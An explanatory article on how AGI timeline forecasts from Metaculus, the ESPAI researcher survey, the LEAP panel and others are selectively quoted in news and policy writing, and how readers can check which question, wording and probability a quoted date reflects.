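# How AGI timeline forecasts are selectively quoted in news, advocacy and policy

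## What selective quotation is and where AGI forecasts come from

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. There is no agreed test for it, and people who study the question disagree by decades about when it will arrive. Researchers, forecasting groups and company leaders have all published dates. Journalists, campaigners and officials quote those dates, often one at a time and in a single sentence. A writer could back up either of the following with a source from 2026:

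- Forecasters think that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027.
- Experts expect AGI around 2050.

The 2027 date comes from *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), posted on 10 November by the AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group. It is a forecast for a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human team in the world working without AI. The forecast assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows development. The 2050 date comes from *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026), which reports the answers several hundred experts gave between 20 April and 11 May. They forecast when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, and their date assumes that this happens before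 2100.

The two forecasts come from different people, concern different events and were made in different months. The month matters because Lifland and colleagues changed their forecast mainly in response to a recent estimate of how fast Anthropic is now making progress, by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities. The panel had answered half a year earlier.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, that differing definitions explain some of the disagreement between forecasts. But people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, still reach very different dates. No single date can represent them all, so the choice of which one to quote is worth checking.

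### True figures and wrong conclusions

Selective quotation means reporting a true figure while leaving out other results or conditions from the same evidence that would change the reader's conclusion. British regulators have worked on a very similar problem for years, in complaints about how politicians use official figures. The working definition in the Office for Statistics Regulation's *A new definition* covers an otherwise accurate statement "that the wider relevant statistical evidence would not support". Its example is interest rates that fell from March to April but stayed above their level at the start of the year. "Interest rates reduced from March to April" is correct. "Interest rates are falling" could mislead because it rests on one month, and "Interest rates are at an all time low" is wrong.

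Official statistics mostly measure things that have happened, whereas a survey of AI researchers measures what they believe. The wider evidence behind a sentence about expert opinion is therefore the rest of the experts' answers. Those experts may be wrong about AGI, so a writer can quote them fairly and still pass on a bad forecast.

The test is whether a reader who saw the full result would conclude something different. For example, a reader might conclude from the 2027 sentence above that AI will be able to do all office work in 2027. That reader would have to reconsider, because the same authors put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at only 35–65%. A reader who concluded only that this group expects automated AI research soon would not have to change their conclusion.

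Whether a statement misleads depends largely on who is assumed to be reading it. Humpherson, in *Whose line is it anyway?*, a blog post for the regulator, suggests asking how a reasonable person would take the statement with no additional information. In 2023 Rishi Sunak, then British prime minister, claimed that "debt is falling". A specialist might have known that the official forecast was for debt to fall as a share of the economy between 2024–25 and 2028–29, but in October 2023 the ratio stood at a record 97.8%. The regulator judged that the average person would have taken the claim to be about the present, or about the effect of government decisions, and that neither reading was true.

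The test does not require proof that the writer meant to mislead. The Office for Statistics Regulation considered using intention and dropped it. Its *Misleadingness* (2021) records that both the regulators and the philosophers it consulted thought judging intent was difficult, subjective and likely to start needless controversy. The regulator does look at whether a claim is repeated, whether it was part of a prepared speech and how prominent the speaker is, but it uses those facts to decide how firmly to respond. This approach suits AGI forecasts because many bad sentences about them probably come from haste, or from copying a figure that someone else had already trimmed, and the reader is equally misinformed whatever the cause.

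Three other things can look like selective quotation. One is a plain error, which gets the figure, or what it measures, wrong. The Forecasting Research Institute made this kind of error when it launched its panel. It had asked panelists to predict what share of the panel would, in December 2030, pick each of several scenarios as the closest match to reality. The average expert expected 23% to pick the "rapid" scenario, and the institute reported this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Readers objected that a candidate predicted to win 55% of the vote does not necessarily have a 55% chance of winning. Adding context would not have fixed the institute's sentence, because the panel never gave that probability. The institute corrected the sentence in its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*, but an automatically generated summary in the comments still has the old version.

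An invented figure has no source. A reader can detect one by asking where the number comes from and getting no answer.

An honest short summary is harder to distinguish from selective quotation, since every summary leaves things out. A dispute from February 2026 is a borderline case. The Forecasting Research Institute had asked when AI would beat superforecasters, people selected for their accuracy in earlier forecasting tournaments, on a benchmark called ForecastBench. Its blog post described the superforecasters as "the most bullish group", with a median date of 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objected that the post left out a passage in the full report saying that many respondents thought the milestone would prove little, partly because the human baseline dates from 2024 and many of the questions favour machines with good access to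 data. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the answer. The post did mention, in half a sentence, that forecasters debate the significance of the result. It summarised the date fairly, and reading the full report would not change anyone's view of the date. But a reader who took "bullish" to mean that superforecasters expect machines to out-forecast them in general would have needed the missing passage to correct that impression.

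### One forecast, several dates

Most serious forecasts of AGI are probability distributions rather than single dates. The forecaster divides 100% among the possible years of arrival, leaving some for "much later" and "never". Suppose someone made such a forecast at the end of 2026, with these invented numbers.

| Year of arrival | Chance in that period | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
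| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
| 2029 | 12% | 24% |
| 2030 | 10% | 34% |
| 2031 | 7% | 41% |
| 2032 | 5% | 46% |
| 2033 | 4% | 50% |
| 2034–2050, spread thinly | 25% | 75% |
| After 2050, or never | 25% | |

The running total passes 10% during 2028, so 2028 is the 10% date. The most likely single year, called the mode, is 2029. The median, the date by which the forecaster gives a 50% chance, is the end of 2033. From this single forecast, a writer could accurately report that the person sees a real chance of AGI by 2028, names 2029 as the most likely year, or gives even odds by the end of 2033. The writer could also accurately report that the person thinks AGI will probably not arrive by 2030, and sees a one in four chance that it will not have arrived by 2050.

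The mode is the easiest of these to misread. In the example it carries only 12%, so the forecaster thinks there is an 88% chance that AGI does *not* arrive in the "most likely" year. It also tends to fall before the median in forecasts of this shape. Arrival cannot happen in the past, but it can slip a very long way into the future, and that long tail pushes the median later while leaving the peak where it was. (An average date does not exist here at all, because part of the probability sits on "never".)

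Real forecasts show the same spread. *AI 2027* (2025), by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, is a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive. The year in its title was the single year they considered most likely, and in November 2025 they added a note that their median dates were somewhat later. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports the 2023 round of the largest researcher survey, in which the 10% and 50% dates for the same event are twenty years apart.

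Forecasts from computer models add another kind of date. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* distinguishes the mode and the median from what it calls the arrival date with median parameters, which the modeller gets by setting every input to its middle value and running the model once. This date can differ significantly from the median of many runs with varied inputs. The group wrote the post partly because newspapers had compared one kind of date with another.

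When a forecast comes from a panel, the median is often the middle member's answer. If three forecasters give 50% dates of 2030, 2050 and 2090, the median is 2050, and the other two dates are 20 and 40 years away from it.

### Who makes the forecasts

Some AGI forecasts come from surveys of people who publish AI research. The main one is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), run by AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the team invited about 20,000 people to the 2023 round, every author it could reach from six leading AI conferences and journals, and about 15% took part. Earlier rounds had drawn on two conferences. The invitation was vague about the subject, to avoid attracting mainly people with strong views on AI risk, and the survey software randomly assigned respondents different versions of some questions. The survey had 352 respondents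 in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in 2024, according to AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. Most respondents do not forecast for a living, and publishing AI research is a different skill from forecasting its progress.

An expert panel surveys the same people repeatedly. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025, began with 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people working on AI policy. It also surveys 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public. The institute describes the survey as monthly, though the eighth wave did not open until late April 2026. Each wave has its own questions, and the eighth was the first to repeat an earlier one, after nine months.

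People decide for themselves whether to take part in forecasting platforms. Metaculus, the platform AGI writers cite most, combines many users' predictions on questions with written rules for what counts as a yes. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review of forecasts by the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, puts the number of responses to Metaculus's best-known AGI question at nearly 2,000. Users can revise their predictions at any time, so the headline figure changes from week to week and means little without the date it was read. 80,000 Hours also suspects that the people who answer are unusually interested in AI.

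The remaining dates come from company leaders and small forecasting teams. Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have all given dates, on no fixed schedule and often without a definition or a probability. They know more than outsiders about the next generation of systems, but they also have products to sell and money to raise. Even a formal company prediction can be unclear. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* has to consider what probability Anthropic gives its own forecast, since a phrase like "we expect" only hints at more than 50%. Small teams such as the AI Futures Project publish their reasoning and probabilities in far more detail, but their forecasts represent only a handful of people and change often. The group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) announced a tentative plan for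 quarterly revisions. The next, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), followed in August, and the November forecast replaced it less than three months later.

### Questions to ask of any quoted figure

The British regulator's 2021 paper lists warning signs that recur in misleading statistics, among them a hand-picked data point, a hand-picked measure, wording broader than the evidence and too much weight on the newest number. AGI forecasts invite all of these, and a few more of their own. Faced with a quoted date, a reader can ask:

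1. What event is the date for, and how did the source define it?
2. How did the survey word the question, and did people who saw another wording give a different answer?
3. Is this a 10% date, a 50% date or a most likely year? Does it hold only if something else happens first?
4. Who answered, how did the organisers find them, and does "experts" describe them fairly?
5. If the writer claims that forecasts have moved, do the old and new figures cover the same event, the same kind of date and comparable people?
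6. If the figure comes from a news story, briefing or policy paper, what did the original source report, and what dropped out on the way?

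## Check which question the number answers

Writers quote either of two Metaculus questions as the site's forecast for AGI. One is about a "weakly general" AI system, and the other, stricter question is about a "general" one. Each requires a single system to meet four conditions. Both lists include a Turing test, in which judges chat with a person and a machine and try to tell which is which.

| | Weakly general AI | General AI |
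|---|---|---|
| Conversation | Passes a Turing test of the kind used for the Loebner Silver Prize, a chatbot contest | Passes a long Turing test in which informed judges try hard to expose the machine |
| Language and knowledge | Scores 90% on puzzles about what a pronoun refers to | Scores at least 75% in every subject, and 90% on average, on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects |
| Problem solving | Beats 75% of students on the SAT maths section, working from images of the pages | Solves 90% of problems at the first attempt on APPS, a programming benchmark |
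| Action | Learns the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge in under 100 hours of play | Assembles a model car from instructions written for people |
| 25% date | 23 September 2026 | 26 March 2028 |
| Median | 3 September 2027 | 8 November 2030 |
| 75% date | 1 November 2029 | October 2036 |

The dates come from the Metaculus question list as of 26 October 2026. The list showed the same figures in July, so they may be a few months old. The medians are three years and two months apart.

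The rules for closing the questions are looser than the conditions. A question can close when someone demonstrates a qualifying system, or when its developers state confidently and credibly that they have one. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts chosen by the author can settle it by vote. Under the weaker question's rules, in a copy credited to Our World in Data (2023), the arrival date is the day someone first described the system in public, even if it is only later judged to qualify. The answer could therefore be a date that has already passed, so in late October the crowd's 25% date could reasonably be a month in the past.

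The gap between the two questions also changes, so you can't convert one date into the other by adding a fixed number of years. In October 2025 the median for the stricter question, Barnett's *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020), was October 2033, more than six years after the weaker question's median of 15 August 2027.

### Finding the question behind a Metaculus date

A quoted date often comes without the name of its question, but the numbers quoted with it can be enough to identify the question. For example, the Longterm Wiki, a reference site, gives a Metaculus median of November 2027 for AGI from "1,700+ forecasters". In October 2025 the weaker question had about 1,700 forecasters and a median in 2027, while the stricter one had about 1,800 and a median in 2033. The wiki's date is almost certainly for the weaker question.

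The title and conditions on a forecast's page define the question, and the web address can be misleading. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) can still be found at an address containing the words "artificial general intelligence".

Headlines tend to drop the word "weakly". For example, The Decoder ran a story titled *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, which the Lifeboat Foundation reposted on 18 July 2023. The story's first sentence includes the qualifier ("a weak human-like AI in January 2026"), and the story later mentions that there are two forecasts. But people who saw only the headline would have thought that machines comparable to humans were two and a half years away, when the forecast was for a program that could pass as a person in a chat, work out what pronouns refer to, do school maths and play an Atari game.

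80,000 Hours uses the stricter question, but its use of the word "expert" can mislead. Its review of "expert forecasts" puts the Metaculus crowd under the heading "Expert forecasters", with a 50% chance of AGI by 2033 as of February 2026. 80,000 Hours counts Metaculus users as experts at forecasting because they have collectively done well at predicting near-term political and economic events, and it openly acknowledges the weaknesses of the group and of the question. If someone shortened this to "experts expect AGI by 2033", most readers would picture AI scientists.

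Neither Metaculus date is a forecast of AI that matches people across most cognitive work. 80,000 Hours points out that even the stricter definition is both too demanding and too easy. A system that could do every remote job would fail if it couldn't build the model car. A system might also meet all four conditions but be unable to do most remote jobs, because none of the conditions tests whether it can work on something for weeks or come up with new scientific ideas.

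The Turing tests are also a problem because somebody has to build a system that pretends to be human and run the test properly. In a discussion under *In what year will we have AGI?*, a question on another forecasting site, one participant wanted to drop the Turing test entirely, partly because they thought nobody would ever carry out a version that fixed its flaws. A lab could have the ability and never bother to prove it, and the official date would then be later than the date the technology arrived.

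### A finding about a method, quoted as a finding about time

The Metaculus cases mostly make AGI look nearer than the evidence supports. A survey by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a professional society, has been quoted in ways that make AGI look too far away. AAAI published the results in March 2025, in a report by 24 researchers on 17 topics. In the chapter on AGI, 76% of respondents rated "scaling up current AI approaches" to yield AGI as "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to succeed.

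Scaling means making models bigger and giving them more data and computing power. The respondents were judging whether this method would work, not when AGI would arrive. Suppose one researcher thinks scaling will fail, but expects somebody to find the missing idea in 2028 and build AGI by 2030. Another thinks scaling will succeed, but not until 2060. The first researcher is in the 76% but expects AGI thirty years earlier than the second.

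Many respondents do seem to have had a missing ingredient in mind. Of those who answered the survey's questions about reasoning, 61.8% thought at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would be symbolic, meaning that they work with explicit rules and logic. Researchers have developed such techniques since the 1950s, so these respondents weren't necessarily waiting for an unknown breakthrough.

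The 76% figure does have some bearing on timing. If the method that companies are betting on won't produce AGI, AGI should arrive later than it would if the method worked. But the length of the delay depends on how soon another method works, which the finding doesn't cover.

It is also hard to know what respondents took "current AI approaches" to include. In March 2025 Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts, listed four drivers of progress: training on large amounts of data, reinforcement learning, letting models compute for longer before they answer, and software that turns models into agents. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) judges that all four have kept working so far. A respondent thinking only of the first would have answered a much narrower question than one thinking of all four.

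The survey had 475 respondents, about 20% of them students and 67% from academia. They could choose which topics to answer questions on. Slightly over 55% answered the questions on reasoning, and 31% answered those on AI with a physical body. If some respondents also skipped the AGI questions, the 76% is a share of fewer than 475 people.

The press made small changes to the finding. Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with the narrower "large language models", and "unlikely" with "dead end". Gizmodo's *AI Experts Say We're on the Wrong Path to Achieving Human-Like AI* reported that scaling "will not be sufficient", although the respondents had given a probability. Both stories overstate how sure the respondents were, but they are at least still about the method.

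An AFP story carried by Digital Journal cited the survey more carefully, in support of a claim by Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, that human-level AI won't come from "just scaling up LLMs". His claim is also about scaling, so the evidence fits it, although "a majority of academics in the field" is a generous description of the respondents.

Brookings' commentary *Are AI existential risks real—and what should we do about them?* (July 2025) uses the survey as evidence about timing. It quotes the finding almost word for word under the heading "How close are we to developing AI models with general intelligence?", answers that AI firms are "not very close", and concludes that there is "still plenty of time" to make superintelligent AI safe. Brookings was disputing the view that scaling will produce AGI and that this will happen by 2030 or sooner. The survey contradicts the claim about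 scaling. Brookings had other arguments against the date, such as diminishing returns from larger training runs and the absence of any evidence that AI agents were close to doing AI research even at a technician's level.

That last argument has since weakened. By August 2026, Claude was leading 26% of the model research and development work at Anthropic on the company's internal measure, up from under 1% in February, according to figures quoted in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* ("Will the AGI 2027 forecast be graded?") (Lee, 2026). The survey respondents may still be right that scaling alone won't produce AGI, but there could still be very little time before it arrives, so their answer doesn't support the conclusion Brookings drew from it.

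The figure was still in use in October 2026. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, follows a claim about Daniel Kokotajlo's timeline with "He isn't alone in that reassessment", and lists the 76% among the article's key takeaways. But the respondents had answered one question, once, at least nineteen months earlier, and it wasn't about when AGI would arrive, so they weren't reassessing anything. Voss also describes them in the summary as "pointing to diminishing returns in hardware efficiency", but the body of the article attributes that argument to Tim Dettmers, a researcher who made it in December 2025, nine months after the survey came out.

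### A date with no question behind it

Some forecasts don't specify a question. The State of AI Report, an annual review by Nathan Benaich of the investment firm Air Street Capital, makes predictions for the next twelve months and grades them a year later. One of the nine predictions in State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) reads, in full, "AGI 2027." The other eight each describe an event, such as Visa or Mastercard introducing a rule on who is liable when an AI agent buys something.

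Lee checked how easily an outsider could grade each of the nine from public information and found that only this one couldn't be graded at all. According to Lee, the only explanation given for it is that AI is progressing so fast that the team expects AGI in 2027.

The report's team has graded 69 predictions of its own since 2018: 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses. In 2025 it predicted that a major retailer would get more than 5% of its online sales from purchases by AI agents, while advertising spending on such agents reached $5 billion. Agents did buy things, but the team couldn't establish that either threshold had been met, so it recorded a miss. It gave a partial hit to a 2018 prediction that deep learning would "continue to dominate the discussion", adding that it was "not entirely clear how to evaluate this". Another 2025 prediction, that AI agents would make a "meaningful" scientific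 discovery, also got a partial hit, because people disagreed about how significant the reported discoveries were. "AGI" is much vaguer than "meaningful", so at the end of 2027 a generous grader could record an AGI prediction as a hit and a strict one could record it as a miss without either breaking a rule.

Lee contrasts this with LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, whose median forecast is 2050. Lee says the panel counts a system as AGI if it outperforms the top 10% of experts on 90% of non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The two dates are 23 years apart, but because nobody knows which event the 2027 date refers to, nobody can say how much of the gap is disagreement about AI.

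Lee also presents the opposing case, that the prediction may be more of a flourish for the report's tenth anniversary than a measurement. People also disagree about what AGI is, so the choice of definition largely determines the date. A demanding definition pushes the date back, while under a loose one AGI may already be here. On this view, leaving the term undefined could be the more honest choice. This seems to describe the problem correctly, but it is a better argument for giving two dates, each with its own definition, than for giving a single date without defining AGI.

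Loose questions can still show which way opinion is leaning. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), a survey of researchers who work on language and computers, deliberately left AGI undefined because some respondents would have objected to any definition. In it, 57% agreed that recent research had brought the field significantly closer to AGI, and 58% that AGI should be an important concern for their field. Even without a definition, these results show that the field was split. But 23% of respondents thought AI could plausibly bring revolutionary change and didn't think AGI should be an important concern, so anyone who read a "no" on AGI as a "no" on big changes from AI would have misjudged nearly a quarter of the sample.

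Todd compared various groups' forecasts with the previous 18 months of progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts had also underestimated it. Company leaders, who are often the vaguest about AGI, were only a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18. This is a good reason not to dismiss them as salespeople. But Todd could only score statements concrete enough to check, and a good record on those doesn't help readers interpret a date for an event the speaker hasn't described.

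It is also hard to tell from loose forecasts whether people expect faster or slower progress than before, because what they mean by "AGI" can change along with their dates. Sequoia Capital's *AI in 2026* describes "AGI in 2027" as a phrase that people in Silicon Valley used casually in conversation until a gradual "walk-back" began in June 2025. Without a definition, a reader can't tell whether these people had come to expect slower progress or had started to mean something more difficult by "AGI". Conversely, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the field whom Voss quotes, suspects some of those who predict imminent AGI of "deliberately lowering the bar". If he is right, their dates would get earlier even if their expectations about the technology stayed the same.

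Fixed definitions avoid this, but a reader still has to know which definition a forecast uses. Metaculus's median date for weakly general AI was 19 days later in the figures displayed in October 2026 than in October 2025, while its median date for general AI was about three years earlier.

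## Check how the survey worded the question

Two survey questions can define almost the same event in different words and get forecasts that are decades apart. ESPAI, the AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, is the best example because it gives different respondents different wordings. It is also one of the most quoted sources on AGI timelines. According to AI Impacts, the paper on its first round was the 16th "most discussed" paper in the world in 2017.

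In the 2023 round, researchers gave a 50% chance that by 2047 machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people. Other researchers, asked about every *occupation* instead, gave a 50% chance by 2116. Most news coverage has used the 2047 date.

### How the survey works

In 2023 AI Impacts offered $50 to each researcher it invited to take its survey, which took about 16 minutes. Before a round opens, the team asks test respondents to take the survey while saying aloud what they think each question means.

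Software randomly assigns each person only some of the survey's questions, so the people who answer one version should be much like the people who answer another. If two large groups give very different answers, the questions are almost certainly the reason.

Most respondents who were asked about human-level AI got a question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". The others got a question about full automation of labor (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to carry out any occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both definitions excluded work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury. Both also included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption", so a job counts as automatable once a machine could do it, even if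 every employer still hires people.

The software also randomly assigned each respondent one of two ways to state their forecasts, which they used throughout. Half gave the number of years until the chance of the event reached 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half gave the chance that it would happen within 10, 20 and 50 years. For HLMI the last period was 40 years because of a mistake in an early round, and AI Impacts kept it at 40 so that the rounds would match.

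The October 2025 version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives these results for three rounds. The number of answers is in brackets, and the 2016 number may include answers the team later threw out as invalid.

| Round | 50% date for HLMI (every task) | 50% date for FAOL (every occupation) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 (259) | 2138 (97) | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 (461) | 2164 (202) | 104 years |
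| 2023 | 2047 (1,714) | 2116 (774) | 69 years |

These figures can differ by a year or two between sources without anyone having misquoted them. The same paper gives 2136 in its text for the 2016 FAOL date. AI Impacts first published the 2022 HLMI date as 2059, and it became 2060 after small changes to the code and data cleaning.

AI Impacts has since published the results of the 2024 round, under a title that ends "sooner than we thought". A writer who wants to say what researchers expect now should start from that round and look up both dates. The news stories and academic citations discussed below rely on the 2023 figures.

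### Asking for a chance instead of a year

Forecasts also depend on how the survey asks for the date, even when the event is defined the same way. In 2023, two groups read the same definition of HLMI. The group asked to name a year for each probability put the 50% date in 2040, 17 years away, while the group asked to name a probability for each year put it in 2057, 34 years away.

The wording of a survey question can change the forecast. The survey asked one group how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) to become 50% likely, and the median answer was 20. It asked another group how likely HLMI was within 20 years, and the median answer was 30%. That group's median reached 50% only when the survey asked about 40 years.

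The effect appears in questions about single jobs as well as in questions about all human work. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024), a reanalysis of the 2023 data, gives the example of retail salespeople. Respondents who were asked how likely it was that machines could do this job by 2043 gave a median answer of 50%. Other respondents were asked for the year in which the chance would reach 50%, and about 85% of them named 2043 or earlier.

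AI Impacts found the same pattern in 2016 and 2022. The January 2024 preprint of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives the two versions of the question equal weight because the team doesn't know whether either is more accurate. The published date of 2047 therefore combines the answers of two groups that would separately have given dates 17 years apart.

### Why occupations came out later than tasks

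An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to think of a job they couldn't do. The researchers who ran the survey expected the two dates to be close. They call the gap surprising and write, "We do not know what accounts for this gap in forecasts."

They suggest some causes for the gap, but these are hard to check because the survey asked some people about HLMI and others about FAOL. The responses don't show whether a researcher who said 2040 for every task would have said 2110 for every job, or would have noticed the conflict and changed one of the answers.

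#### The questions that came before

People given the FAOL question began by forecasting when machines could fully take over four jobs: truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher. They then named an existing job they thought would be among the last to be automated, and forecast a year for that. After this, the survey asked them about all jobs. Someone who had just answered 2120 for one job couldn't consistently give an earlier year for all of them. The HLMI question didn't follow a similar series of questions about specific jobs.

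This explanation is plausible and fits the direction of the gap. But everyone who answered the FAOL question had gone through the same sequence, so there is no group to compare them with. AI Impacts could test the idea by asking some respondents the FAOL question without the questions that lead up to it, or by asking some HLMI respondents to name the hardest task first.

#### Jobs and tasks as different things

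The 2023 results provide better evidence that researchers treat a job as more than its tasks. The 50% date for fully automating the job of AI researcher is later than the date for HLMI, which makes little sense if HLMI means every task, since an AI researcher's work consists of tasks. Respondents also thought it would take 19 years before AI could carry out a machine-learning study and write a paper good enough for a leading conference, five years sooner than HLMI.

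Besides writing papers, a researcher has to choose what to work on, supervise students and persuade colleagues. These are also tasks, so the HLMI definition covers them. The word "task" probably made respondents think of things like writing a paper, while "occupation" reminded them of the rest of the job.

#### Physical work

The preprint raises the possibility that people imagine physical work when they think about jobs, and forget about it when they think about tasks. The survey's own data count against this as the main cause. When respondents named a job that would be among the last to go, the largest group of answers (91) was in computing and mathematics, followed by 77 in the sciences. Healthcare had 56, management 49, and arts, entertainment, sports and media 39. Few of the jobs in the top two groups depend on strong arms or deft hands, and neither does AI research. (The respondents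 work in computing themselves, and they may have overestimated how hard they are to replace.)

#### Adoption

Respondents may also have estimated when machines *will* do every job, which would add decades for laws, habits and investment. The wording rules this reading out, but people can miss an instruction. Sarma and colleagues, whose review for RAND reports both dates, describe the FAOL estimate as one that "requires not just capability but also economic deployment". If researchers reviewing AGI forecasts can read the question that way, some people filling in a 16-minute survey probably did too, though how many is unknown. The published version of the paper omits this suggestion and the one about physical work.

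#### A condition on one question only

Only the HLMI question told people to assume that "human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption". A researcher who expects a world war or a collapse in funding would have set that aside when dating HLMI but could have included it when dating FAOL. For this to explain much of the 69-year gap between the two dates, many researchers would have to think such a disaster is likely. The authors say only that it is conceivable.

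#### Answers given without much thought

All of these explanations are more plausible if respondents didn't have firm views, and there are several signs that they didn't. Only 7.6% said they had previously given "a great deal" of thought to when HLMI or something like it would arrive. The team also discarded 555 answers from 206 people because the probabilities fell over time, even though a milestone can't be less likely to have been reached by 2070 than by 2040.

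The group's answers don't fit together either. In 2023 respondents expected machines to do *every* task better than people in 24 years, but they thought AI would need 27 years before it could solve a long-standing open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, which is itself a task. One wouldn't expect these answers from people who had worked out a view of the next thirty years. They don't strictly contradict each other, though, because different people answered the two questions, and a machine could be better than all human mathematicians and still fail to solve a particular problem.

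A lack of settled views explains how a few preliminary questions, or a word like "occupation", could move the answer so far, but not why the FAOL dates are later rather than earlier. Most likely, researchers had only loose opinions, and the FAOL questions led them to think about obstacles that the HLMI question didn't bring up. If so, neither 2047 nor 2116 is what researchers "really" believe. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion on this "undefined or unstable", and might object even to saying that the experts disagree.

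### How thousands of answers become one date

No respondent has to have said 2047 for it to be the survey's result. The team calculates the date in several steps:

1. Take the three points each respondent gave, for example a 10% chance within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50.
2. Fit a smooth curve to them, called a gamma distribution, which gives that person's probability for every year.
3. For each year, average everyone's probabilities.
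4. Find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2040 at 5%, 20% and 95%, the average is 40%, even though two of the three think it is quite unlikely. The median is 20%. Both are reasonable summaries, so the 2047 date may depend on the choice to use the average.

Adamczewski reran the calculation with different choices at each step. The curve in step 2 has only two adjustable parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points, and it fits some people's answers very badly. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve put it at 99.98%. Yet replacing these curves with more flexible ones that match every answer exactly hardly changed the combined forecast.

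Using the median probability in step 3 instead of the average had a larger effect, mostly at the earliest and latest dates. For both HLMI and FAOL, the median is lower than the average at early dates, because a minority of respondents with very high probabilities pull the average up. At later dates the median is higher, because people who think the event may never happen pull the average down. The two curves cross in between, and the 50% dates stay very close to the published ones.

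Averaging the years people gave doesn't work, because some wrote "never", which the team recorded as 100 million years. Among people who named years, the average time until a 50% chance of full automation of labor (FAOL) is about 784,000 years, while the median is 70.

Combining the two questions moved the headline date much more than changing the statistical methods did. Adamczewski, who argues that HLMI and FAOL can be treated as two wordings of one question, pooled the answers with equal weight. The pooled 50% date, calculated from middle probabilities and the more flexible curves, is 2073, which is 26 years later than the HLMI date and 43 years earlier than the FAOL date.

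Adamczewski's reason for pooling is that most readers will remember one number whatever the authors do, and publishing two makes it easy for people to choose the one that suits them. The authors had also combined answers from people who named years with answers from people who named probabilities, even though the two sets differed greatly, so it would be inconsistent to keep HLMI and FAOL apart on principle.

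There are also good reasons not to pool the answers. A reader who sees 2073 can't tell that it lies between two very different results, and nobody in the survey answered a question about "all tasks or occupations". The date also depends on how the two questions are weighted. More than twice as many people answered the HLMI question, so weighting each respondent equally would give HLMI more influence and should make the date earlier. Adamczewski has only "moderate" confidence that pooling is an improvement.

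The more useful suggestion in the reanalysis is to stop quoting a single year. Adamczewski's short version is that the surveyed experts think full automation is unlikely (20%) to be feasible by 2048 but will probably (80%) be feasible by 2103. The longer version adds that they disagree widely, with the middle half of respondents giving chances from 1% to 60% for 2048.

Readers of the original charts could easily miss this disagreement, because the narrow shaded band around the average line shows only how precisely the survey measured the average. A band wide enough to contain 95% of the individual forecasts would cover almost the whole chart.

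The FAOL date describes individual opinions especially poorly. For 2080 and 2100, one large cluster of respondents put the chance of FAOL close to zero, and another put it close to 100%. The average of 50% in 2116 combines people who are nearly sure of FAOL with people who nearly rule it out. Opinions on HLMI are also spread out, but they don't split into two camps.

AI Impacts planned to use Adamczewski's code for later rounds of the survey. Anyone who compares a 2024 date with 2047 or 2116 should therefore check that AI Impacts calculated both dates the same way.

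### Headlines that kept one question

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* gives both dates in its abstract. One sentence gives 2047 for every task, and the next, introduced with "however", gives 2116 for every occupation. AI Impacts wrote on its blog that the two questions "got very different answers", as they always had. It also said that human-level performance was now expected one to five decades earlier than before, a range that covers the change in both forecasts.

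VentureBeat's headline gave a 50% chance of AI beating humans at all tasks in 20 years. The story explained both questions and gave both dates, so it misled only people who didn't read past the headline, though that may be most of those who saw it. In the autumn of 2025, after the paper had appeared in a journal and when the survey answers were two years old, PYMNTS also based a headline on HLMI, *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*. The article's opening paragraph mentions full automation of labor as one of the survey's milestones but gives no date for it.

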